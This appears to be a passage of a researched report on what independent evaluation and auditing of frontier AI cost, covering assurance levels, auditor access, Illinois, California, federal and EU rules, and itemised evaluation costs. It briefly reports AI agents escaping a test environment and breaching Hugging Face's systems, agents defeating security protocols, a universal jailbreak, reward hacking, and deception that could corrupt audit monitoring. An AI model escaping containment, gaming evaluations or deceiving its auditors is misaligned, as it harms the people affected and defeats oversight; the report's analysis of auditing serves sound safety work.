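# What independent evaluation and auditing of frontier AI costs, and where it can be located

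## What counts as evaluation and audit capacity for frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what such systems can do at a given time. The few companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are usually called frontier developers. They test their own models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and publish part of what they find. A small field of government institutes, non-profits and firms also tests these models independently and, more recently, examines how the companies behave. The field's capacity consists of the people, tools, premises and rights it can use. Estimating the cost of that capacity requires care about what to include, because people use the word "audit" for anything from a few weeks of queries over the internet to years of inspection inside a company.

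### Evaluation, verification and audit

An evaluation tests what a model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. For example, in April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Verification checks whether one specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing used in a training run. An audit is an outside check of a developer's safety claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. It normally includes evaluations and verifications, but covers the company as well as the model.

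These distinctions come from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which was published with the launch of AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits (Fortune, 2026). The paper uses "evaluation" a little more widely, for measurements of organisations as well as of models. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) instead uses "audit" more widely, to include exploratory tests and monitoring. The same work may therefore be counted as an audit in one source and an evaluation in another.

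The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, sorts outside work by whether it confirms a developer's own tests, probes the model with the outsiders' own methods, or supplements the developer's team when it lacks people or expertise. Supplementary work is hard to classify. Under an agreement reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company Goodfire will analyse OpenAI's models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings. Such work builds skills that an auditor needs, but counting all of it as oversight would overstate how much checking takes place.

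Brundage and colleagues use "abstraction error" for the mistake of examining one part correctly and then treating the result as a finding about the whole. GPT-5.5 shows how easily this could happen. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak (a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across the board) after six hours of trying. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration. Its finding therefore applied to the version it had attacked and did not show whether the version on sale was safe.

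### The four AI Assurance Levels

Financial auditors distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance according to how thoroughly they have checked. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar scale for frontier AI, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An audit reaches a higher level mainly when the auditor has more access. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs to a model and reads the outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its chain-of-thought (its written intermediate reasoning). White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its architecture and its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Auditors need separate permission for access to documents, source code, training data and staff, which are outside the model.

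| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the audit can catch | What can still escape it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an external interface; a few internal documents; signed company statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to elicit; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
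| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access; samples of training logs; computing records; internal safety arguments; staff across several functions | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; any process or decision the auditor chooses | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
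| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure; facilities, at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of |

The big step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, an auditor can find errors and carelessness but has to assume the company isn't lying. The auditor can drop most of that assumption at AAL-3 and all of it at AAL-4, which is modeled on arms-control inspection, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can.

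The scale is a proposal, and several contributors to the paper work for organisations that would carry out such audits. The boundaries between its levels are also less clear than the numbering suggests. The paper describes AAL-1 as resting on black-box access, but it also gives AAL-1 auditors access to the chain-of-thought, which its own definitions classify as gray-box. Still, the scale links an audit's price to the degree of confidence it provides, and without some such link it is hard to see what distinguishes an expensive audit from a cheap one.

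In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level reached in practice. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 possible in 2027 if significant investment began soon. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six embedded evaluators from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, California) access comparable to that of its own staff. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the company withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Withholding architecture details probably keeps the arrangement below AAL-3, since white-box access includes architecture by definition.

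### What capacity consists of

Stein and colleagues reduce an auditor's needs to competence, access, and capacity in the narrow sense of staff and money. A longer list is more useful for estimating costs, because the items have very different prices and some have none.

Skilled staff are the scarcest part of this capacity. An audit requires people who understand AI evaluation, security and corporate governance, and specialists such as biologists where weapons are the concern. Few organisations have all of this expertise, so Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to assemble a team from several. They roughly estimate from public information that the dedicated workforce was a few hundred full-time employees at the start of 2026.

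Evaluators work with test suites, collections of tasks with rules for scoring. A suite loses much of its value once its tasks leak into a model's training data, because the model may then score well from memory. Evaluators therefore keep suites private, but Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to promise not to train on evaluation data. In biosecurity, publishing the answer key may itself be dangerous.

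Evaluators also need something to compare a raw score with, such as a human baseline, which measures how long skilled people take on a task or how well they do it. An expert would need an estimated 20 hours to complete UK AISI's 32-step attack. Making such an estimate costs little, but measuring the figure with ten experts, at 20 hours each, would take 200 hours of specialist labour for this one task, and a suite may hold many tasks.

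Running the tests takes computing power, and outsiders generally have a fraction of what developers' own teams have. Testers also need workable access to the model. Brundage and colleagues describe evaluators who struggled with very low query limits, faults that appeared only after hours of running, and models that changed mid-test.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested experimentally how far money can make up for poor access. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied each auditor's depth of access to the model under audit, number of queries, and size. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access did in estimating whether a model treated two groups differently, but access was decisive in catching a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. For detecting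 lies in the replies of four large language models, access to a single hidden layer (one stage of the model's internal processing) was crucial, while queries and size helped modestly. The first two tasks used small models built for the purpose, and "compute" meant the size of the auditor's own network, so the results don't show what it would cost to test a frontier model. They do suggest that a bigger budget can replace access for some audits, but is a poor substitute where the developer may be cheating.

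Auditors with deeper access need secure premises. Those who handle weights or unreleased models may have to work on monitored laptops in the developer's offices, or in a clean room, an isolated environment for sensitive material. The tests also have to be hidden from the developer, which could otherwise prepare for them. Software may eventually provide some of this protection. OpenMined, a non-profit, has tried its PySyft system with Anthropic and UK AISI inside secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a processor, but as of January 2026 only on small systems outside production.

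An evaluator's legal authority determines how much use it can make of its other resources. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report. A larger team would have faced the same restrictions. UK AISI's position with GPT-5.5 was similar in that OpenAI had no obligation to act on the institute's findings.

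Evaluators' right to publish also varies. Those in Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need the company's approval before they release findings, whereas METR may publish without it, subject to narrow redactions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a voluntary checklist for evaluators that sets a baseline for independence, access and transparency but does not require access to the development process or to the people who build the systems.

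### Who supplies it

Four kinds of organisation supply this work. Government institutes such as UK AISI can draw on a state's security expertise, including in classified areas where developers may lack the data to run tests themselves. Most independent evaluators are non-profits, as CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes, and METR is the example cited most often. Commercial evaluators work for a fee. Security companies also carry out evaluations, as Irregular did when it assessed the cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025.

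Accounting and certification firms make up the fourth group, and they are by far the largest employers and the newest to this particular job. They already certify companies against general information-security standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and some leading developers buy that service. It says little about whether a model is dangerous or whether thieves could copy its weights. The closest example in frontier AI so far is Accenture, a consultancy rather than an accounting firm, which Anthropic has engaged as an evaluator. (Private assessors that a government licenses could come from any of the three private groups.)

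Researchers disagree about how to divide evaluation and auditing between public bodies and private auditors. Stein and colleagues compared nine inspection regimes, mostly American, and concluded that public bodies should take part directly in the most sensitive model tests and leave governance audits, security audits and black-box tests largely to a supervised private market. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the auditing under public oversight, partly because governments struggle to hire and keep experts. Neither paper measured which arrangement produces better audits. The choice affects cost because it determines whether public or private pay scales apply.

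### How to compare the sums

Building a test suite, measuring a human baseline and fitting out a secure room are one-off costs, while salaries, rent and most computing recur every year. The total annual cost is the one-off cost divided by the number of years that what it paid for stays useful, plus the recurring cost. For example, a hypothetical suite that costs $900,000 to build and $100,000 a year to run costs $400,000 a year if it lasts three years. If its tasks leak after one year, the figure is $1 million. Nobody can be sure in advance how long a suite will last, so any yearly figure for evaluation is less certain than it looks.

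The useful measure for staff is the all-in cost of one full-time worker, which includes salary, benefits, management, premises and other overhead. This is always higher than the salary in a job advertisement. It also differs from an organisation's budget divided by its headcount, because the budget may cover computing, grants or outside contractors.

Published budgets can't be read as the cost of testing, because research and testing usually share one budget and donated computing is missing from the accounts. Both problems apply to METR. It relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but AI companies give it model access and tokens (the units in which they meter use), which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. The European Union's code of practice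 for general-purpose models calls on developers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators such access for free. Evaluators' accounts also don't show the staff time that developers spend on every engagement. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists this staff time among the drawbacks of placing evaluators inside a company.

Differences in currency and date also make funding figures hard to compare. A government may announce several years of funding as a single sum, and may not have spent it yet. A fair comparison therefore gives each figure in its original currency with its year, separates one-off from yearly funding, and divides multi-year totals by the number of years before comparing them with annual figures. It converts to US dollars only when comparing two sums directly. Even then, equal sums can pay for different amounts of work,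 because most of the money goes on salaries and a dollar buys more of a researcher's time in London than in San Francisco.

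## Which laws and pledges create the demand?

As of late November 2026, no American law in force requires a frontier developer to let an outsider check it. Illinois will be the first state to require this, from 1 January 2028. The European Commission can already evaluate models, at times of its choosing. Everything else is voluntary or still a proposal. The table gives the main terms of each instrument and rough counts of companies, which are explained later in this section.

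| Instrument | Who must undergo a check | Who does the checking | How often | From when | Companies (author's estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | A competent third party with no financial interest | Yearly | 1 January 2028 | 5 to 10 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (laws) | Nobody | Registered auditors, including credentialed IVOs | No set interval | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | None |
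| FRONTIER Act, audit (bill) | "Large" frontier developers | A competent third party with no financial interest | Yearly | One year after enactment | 5 to 10 |
| FRONTIER Act, assessment (bill) | "Very large" frontier developers | An IVO with a federal licence | Continuously, with a report at least every six months | One year after the first IVO with free capacity gets a licence | 5 to 7 |
| EU AI Act (law) | Providers of general-purpose models | The AI Office or experts whom the Commission appoints | When the AI Office decides | 2 August 2026 | 10 to 20 with the riskiest models |
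| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Signatories with the riskiest models | Qualified external evaluators | For each new model, with exceptions | 2025 | 5 to 10 |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Signatories | An external auditor or evaluator | Not stated | 29 September 2026 | 6 signatories |

### Illinois and the missing profession

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, which is a company's written rules for finding and limiting catastrophic risks. SB 315 adds an audit requirement, which neither of those laws has, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out. According to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026), the main duties fall on "large frontier developers",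 a class that starts above $500 million.

The law's disclosure and whistleblower duties take effect on 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit duties a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor needs a period of conduct to examine, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the provisions on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results.

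Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) fairly describes the law as a move from disclosure to verification. But the auditor verifies only whether the company followed its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. Even this narrow check calls for an audit at level AAL-2 on Brundage and colleagues' scale.

James and Chase Malackowski argue, in an article carried by The Korea Times, that Illinois has required audits by a profession that does not exist. By their account, the law requires only that an auditor follow generally accepted auditing standards, share no financial interest with the developer, and show competence, including experience with people who understand frontier-model safety. Illinois has no licence or registry for these auditors, and no board to discipline bad ones. Accounting firms know how to check an organisation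 against written controls, but they have not yet worked frontier expertise into a method that meets professional standards. Specialist evaluators have that expertise, but they test models and don't sign formal opinions on a company's compliance.

The Malackowskis co-founded an AI assurance company, AIQA Global, so they have an interest in seeing this profession built. Their description of the gap still looks right, but they go too far in suggesting that the law excludes the many evaluators who have research relationships with developers. The rule they describe concerns financial interests, so an unpaid evaluator such as METR might still qualify, unless its free model access counts as a financial interest.

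They also claim that professions always form in the same order: somebody finds a way to measure a new technology, a profession grows around the measurement, and then the market trusts it. Underwriters Laboratories, founded in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products, fits this account. Their example of the US Securities Acts of 1933 and 1934 fits less well, because by their account Congress built a profession by deciding who was qualified to examine company accounts. A legal duty can evidently come before the profession forms and draw auditors in. Illinois has allowed a short time for this to happen, about 18 months (author's arithmetic).

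The more likely failure is a weak audit that satisfies the statute. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CalMatters that legal requirements carry this risk. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the CalMatters story as carried by Jefferson Public Radio, reports that he and his colleagues conclude that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to meet a rule. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who wrote AB 1405, thinks strong legal requirements can prevent tests done for show. Both could be right, depending on how much the law specifies, and Illinois's law specifies little.

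### California regulates the auditors first

California has started by regulating who may audit, through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, but no developer has to hire an auditor.

AB 1405 sets up the registry. From 1 January 2029, nobody in California may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, applicants list their certifications, describe their services and submit an operating procedure that refers to recognised standards. An applicant could do all of this without ever having found a dangerous ability in a model.

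The rules on independence are stricter. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. They have to keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Licensed accountants in good standing automatically meet some of the independence and reporting rules, which gives accounting firms an early advantage.

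SB 813 includes a test of auditors' competence, which Illinois lacks, but the test is voluntary. To become an IVO, an applicant must show the agency that it has expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing the metrics and methods for doing so. IVOs then report each year to the agency and the legislature on matters such as their methods and funding. Developers have a modest reason to use IVOs, because if someone sues over harm from a model, the fact of an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The agency must also let developers reuse substantially similar work, including audits under SOC 2 or ISO 42001 (a standard for managing AI), after an analysis of the gaps. This makes verification cheaper but could make it less thorough where the earlier work was a general security audit.

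Nine days after signing these laws, Newsom brought some of their deadlines forward by about a year. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents, some acting together, that had defeated companies' security protocols. The agency now has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for IVOs. The date for opening the registry is less clear, because the analysis on Mondaq gives both 1 May 2027 and 1 December 2027.

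The order also convened four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Their advice fed into a Government Operations Agency report dated 16 November, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which proposes making the voluntary system compulsory. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state would set baseline standards, and licensed IVOs would turn them into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or lacked technical skill, and might itself assign auditors to companies.

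Accounts of the report differ on whom it would cover. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to standards for "all AI companies", while UA.News refers to major developers of advanced models. The first reading could cover hundreds of firms and the second perhaps ten. The legislature will have to choose, since the recommendations bind no one until it passes a bill. Legislators can propose one from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

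### The FRONTIER Act's two tiers

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, combines a duty like Illinois's with a licensing system like the one California is considering. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with other sponsors on 23 July 2026, and that the House referred it to two committees. In September Ted Lieu, who co-chairs the House AI caucus, was still calling for a committee vote. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

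The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used to modify it later. A company that trains one is "large" if, together with its affiliates, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. It is "very large" if they took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period. Very large developers have all the obligations of large ones, plus additional ones.

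The federal bill would require every large developer to have a yearly audit of whether it followed its own framework. The auditor would have to show competence, "including experience employing or contracting with" people who have technical expertise in frontier-model safety. This is close to the Illinois rule, and it also lacks a licence or registry for auditors. For this tier, the bill does not address the objection.

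Very large developers would have to retain an IVO licensed by a new Under Secretary in the Department of Commerce. Applicants for a licence must demonstrate independence from the AI industry and submit a plan that sets out their benchmarks and methods, explains how these will keep up with the technology, and gives the technical qualifications of the people doing the work. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the IVO departs seriously from its plan, its methods become obsolete, or models it verified turn out not to be safe enough and it had failed to warn of the problem.

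An IVO would also have to judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards are adequate, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is harder than checking whether a company ran the tests it promised to run, because there is no accepted method for the calculation. An auditor would have to estimate, for example, the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon, and weigh it against the model's value to everyone else. The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to write rules for IVOs, including minimum requirements for their assessments.

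An IVO would probably need a standing team, since a firm that visited once a year could hardly meet its obligations. Besides reporting every six months, an IVO would have seven days to file a supplement after concluding that an earlier finding no longer held, and 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce to an imminent catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary could also order extra assessments at any time.

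The bill's most practical response to the missing profession is to delay the duty to hire an IVO until a year after Commerce licenses the first one with capacity to take on a client. If nobody qualifies, the duty never begins. This avoids forcing companies to hire unqualified auditors, but slow licensing would delay the strongest part of the bill. The bill also tries to attract entrants by protecting licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs exist, how independent they are, whether they can meet demand, and what keeps others out.

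Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wants a government agency to review the most advanced models instead. He argues that third-party audits alone are not enough, according to the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, which relays reports by the Washington Examiner. The newsletter supports the private system but warns that developers could wait months for one of a few assessors, and that those rejected might never learn why. It proposes that Congress publish waiting times and let developers take evidence from one assessor to another. It also calls the yearly market review "useful and late", because a report on a concentrated market arrives after the market has formed. The criticism is reasonable, although a single agency could also develop a queue.

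The bill would also displace some of the demand that state laws create. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that states could not impose new substantive obligations on developers concerning audits, verification or incident reports for catastrophic risk, and it names the Illinois and New York statutes and California's SB 53 as targets. The bill would probably block California's November proposals too. AB 1405 might survive because it places duties on auditors, while the summary refers to obligations on developers.

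### Europe's powers and the White House pledge

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the regulator, the AI Office, evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents a company has supplied are not enough to establish compliance, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the Union. The Commission may appoint experts to do this work, who must have relevant expertise and be independent of AI providers. It may also request access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Act sets no schedule for evaluations, so a company might face several in a year or none.

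Regular demand in Europe comes from the Code of Practice of 2025, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act. For models with systemic risk, signatories agree to test the model themselves and to have qualified external evaluators test it too. Qualified evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, skill in evaluating models and adequate information security. A developer may skip the external test if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if the developer searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The second exception resembles the FRONTIER Act's delayed start because a shortage of evaluators reduces the demand for them, but it is weaker because the developer runs the search.

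The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is even looser. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the results. The National Law Review notes that it contains no auditor qualifications, test methods, duty to publish, or penalty for a company that does nothing. It commits the signatories to an outside check before any American statute requires one, and it says the steps might later become law. So far, it is hard to tell whether the accord has led to any agreements that companies would not have made anyway.

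### How many companies are involved

Any count of the developers these rules cover is rough, because no government has published a list and companies seldom disclose how much computing power they used to train a model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are almost certainly large enough to fall under the Illinois rules and both tiers of the federal bill. Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the largest Chinese developers are borderline. Their status depends on whether one of their own models has passed 10²⁶ operations and, for foreign companies, on how far American law applies to them. The European count is higher mainly because the AI Act presumes systemic risk from 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the federal bill's figure.

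The thresholds also cover different kinds of company. A laboratory with $60 million in revenue and $1 billion in development costs over three years would be subject to the federal audit duty but not the Illinois one. A company with high revenue that trained a single frontier model cheaply could be covered in Illinois but exempt from the federal bill.

If eight developers count as large and six of those as very large, the FRONTIER Act would generate at least eight audits and twelve IVO assessments a year, or 20 reports in total (author's arithmetic). Illinois alone would generate eight reports. These are small numbers for a profession. Besides the possible shortage of assessors discussed in the newsletter, there may be a shortage of clients, since half a dozen may not be enough to keep many competing firms in business. Most growth would have to come from longer and deeper engagements, unless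 California extends its rules to all AI companies.

### What the rules fix about location

The published terms of these instruments do not require an auditor to live or keep an office in a particular place. California comes closest, since people who offer or conduct covered audits in the state must register. It is unclear whether an evaluator in London who tests a Californian company's model over the internet would have to do so. It is also unclear whether an audit done in San Francisco to meet Illinois's requirements would count as a covered audit, because registrants must list the Californian laws under which they work.

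A federal licence would determine who may act as an IVO but not where, although Commerce could add conditions in its regulations. The Malackowskis hope Chicago will become the home of the new profession, but the Illinois qualification rule, as they describe it, gives a Chicago firm no advantage over one in New York. In Europe, the AI Office's own staff would do their evaluations in Brussels, while the Commission's outside experts and the Code's evaluators could work elsewhere. Gottheimer's plan would constrain location the most, since an agency's reviewers would be federal employees.

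Security terms may matter more than any of this. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives would let large developers require auditors to review material on the company's premises and forbid them to copy or remove it. An auditor could have its registered office anywhere and still have to send people to the developer. Many developers are in California, which the state's governor says is home to 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies.

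## What does one evaluation or audit cost?

The cost of an evaluation depends mainly on how much of it already exists. Running an existing set of tasks on one more model may cost tens of thousands of dollars. Writing the tasks and measuring how long people take to complete them can cost close to a million dollars, as can having a team work inside a developer for months. Contract prices are hard to find, and METR has none because it takes no payment. An estimate therefore has to add up the cost of each part of the work.

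### The parts of one evaluation

Suppose an evaluator writes 30 tasks of 40 hours each to test whether a model can do software and hacking jobs that would take a skilled person a week. The table estimates the cost of this work using the author's own assumptions and arithmetic. It uses an all-in cost of $350,000 a year per staff member, a figure explained in the later section on how much capacity would be enough.

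| Part | Calculation | Cost | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking the tasks | 30 tasks × 80 hours × $150 | $360,000 | Once |
| Human baselines | 30 tasks × 3 attempts × 40 hours × $150 | $540,000 | Once |
| Setting up the model and checking its results | 4 people for a month | $117,000 | For each model |
| Running the model | 30 tasks × 6 runs × $180 | $32,000 | For each model |
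| Writing the report and agreeing redactions | 2 people for a month | $58,000 | For each model |

Evaluating the first model costs about $1.1 million, and evaluating the second costs about $207,000. If the tasks stay private long enough to test ten models, the average cost per model falls to just under $300,000. The figure of 80 hours to write a task is a guess. A suite of short questions would cost far less.

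METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the work staff do in a mostly automatic evaluation. They first get the model working and use a small practice set to choose and adjust the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and lets it act over many steps. They then launch six runs of every task, about 1,000 runs in all. These should finish in a day but typically take at least one to two weeks, because the infrastructure breaks or tasks need repair. Several people then review runs that look like reward hacking, in which a model gets the score without doing the work.

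### Human baselines

The cost of human baselines is the number of tasks × attempts per task × hours per attempt × hourly rate. Thirty tasks with three attempts each, at 40 hours per attempt and $150 an hour, would cost $540,000. The $150 rate is what METR (2026) used to value skilled labour in a July study of AI agents.

One attempt per task would cut the bill to $180,000, but people's times vary too much for a single attempt to be reliable. In a January note on the limits of its measurements, METR (2026) calculated that using the arithmetic mean of its successful baselines instead of the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very slow attempts, would raise the averages by about 25%. METR leaves failed attempts out of its time estimates because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, but somebody still has to pay for those hours.

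*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) reports METR's first large set of baselines, which took 2,529 hours across more than 800 attempts. At $150 an hour, that time would cost about $379,000 (author's arithmetic). On the two suites with the longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. At that rate, an evaluator who wants three successes per task would need about six attempts, which would raise the $540,000 to roughly $1.05 million if failures last as long as successes.

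*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* says that people attempting the tasks had an incentive to drop those they were stuck on, and that most attempts effectively ended at eight hours. This kept costs down, but it probably made the hardest tasks look shorter than they are, because only the quicker people finished them.

Baselines get more expensive as models improve because evaluators need tasks that the model sometimes fails. METR summarises a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. A suite of only two-hour tasks can't distinguish between two models that both complete nearly all of them.

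With 30 tasks and three attempts at each, human baselines cost $27,000 for two-hour tasks, $216,000 for 16-hour tasks and $2.16 million for tasks that take a working month of 160 hours (author's arithmetic). The cost doubles whenever the task length doubles. The newsletter Understanding AI described the length of tasks that models can complete as doubling every six or seven months, and expected models to reach month-long tasks in 2028 if that pace held. Baselines that kept up with the models would then cost 11 to 16 times as much after two years. METR already warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Recruitment is also a limit, because few good security engineers will take a month off to attempt a test problem, whatever the hourly rate.

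A cheaper alternative is to ask someone to estimate how long a task would take. Kwa and colleagues relied on researchers' estimates for 21 tasks. Nobody completed the HCAST contributor's task under test conditions, and according to the contributor, METR's estimate relied on the hours reported by the contributor's own tester. The contributor trusts such estimates even less than the measured times. The estimates may be good enough to show a trend over many models, but a developer that disliked a result could easily challenge them.

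### Running the model

Inference, the computing needed to run a trained model, is the cost outsiders notice most. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens models used on three benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. But running the best model at the time became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because newer models were larger and reasoned at greater length.

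Safety evaluators mostly face the rising price, since their job is to test the newest models. The trend is rough because the paper's frontier samples contain only five to seven models per benchmark and it leaves out newer tests of agents, which the researchers say are becoming prohibitively expensive. The paper also counts only a single run of each benchmark. Epoch AI, the research organisation that supplied the records, ran many models 8 to 16 times to get a steady score, so the real bill for those models was correspondingly higher. A single pass through SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, already cost thousands of dollars for the most expensive models.

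Epoch AI controls this cost by fixing a budget. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a benchmark of 68 unsolved mathematics problems. Each model gets one attempt per problem, and each attempt is limited to $300 and 72 hours. The maximum is therefore $20,400 per model (author's arithmetic), and the run with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost roughly $20,000. The model solved two problems, for $218 and $247. Epoch AI then tried again with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, it spent more than $220,000, and GPT-6 Astra solved five problems.

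Each successful attempt cost $47 to $1,384, so almost all of the money went on failures. This matters more for safety tests than for mathematics, because an evaluator can sometimes show for a few hundred dollars that a model has a dangerous ability, but has to pay for many failed attempts to support the claim that it lacks one. That claim can also change. In Epoch AI's tests, problem 1 looked out of GPT-6 Astra's reach after the first $20,000, but the model later solved it in two of four attempts.

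Some tests need computing power beyond what it takes to run the model. In its July study, METR set agents to speed up the training of a small language model. It made six runs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* puts the cost at up to $10,000 each, so together they cost at most about $60,000 (author's arithmetic). For most runs, 70–90% of the cost was for experiments on specialised processors rather than for the agent's tokens. METR gave its agents continuous access to the hardware and thinks a better set-up would cost much less. It also had to repeat the measurements afterwards, and found that the apparent gains by two of the older models were noise.

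Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, estimates that current frontier models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen. By this account, bills grow because the tasks are getting longer. A 40-hour task at $150 an hour costs $6,000 in human labour, and 3% of that is the $180 per run in the table above.

Evaluators should probably budget for more. When the philosopher Toby Ord asked METR for cost data, he learned that its headline figures show the best performance attainable regardless of cost, so they are not a guide to economical testing. Failed runs can also use up their whole budget. In the extreme case where a model costs as much per run as a person, the 180 runs would cost $1.08 million (author's arithmetic), and inference would be the largest expense.

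### Laboratory trials

An uplift trial compares people who have a model's help with people who don't, to test whether the model would help a beginner do dangerous laboratory work. This is a more direct test than tasks on a computer, which can't settle the question. The research organisation Active Site ran an uplift trial between June and August 2025, in which 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a laboratory, some with AI models and the rest with only the internet.

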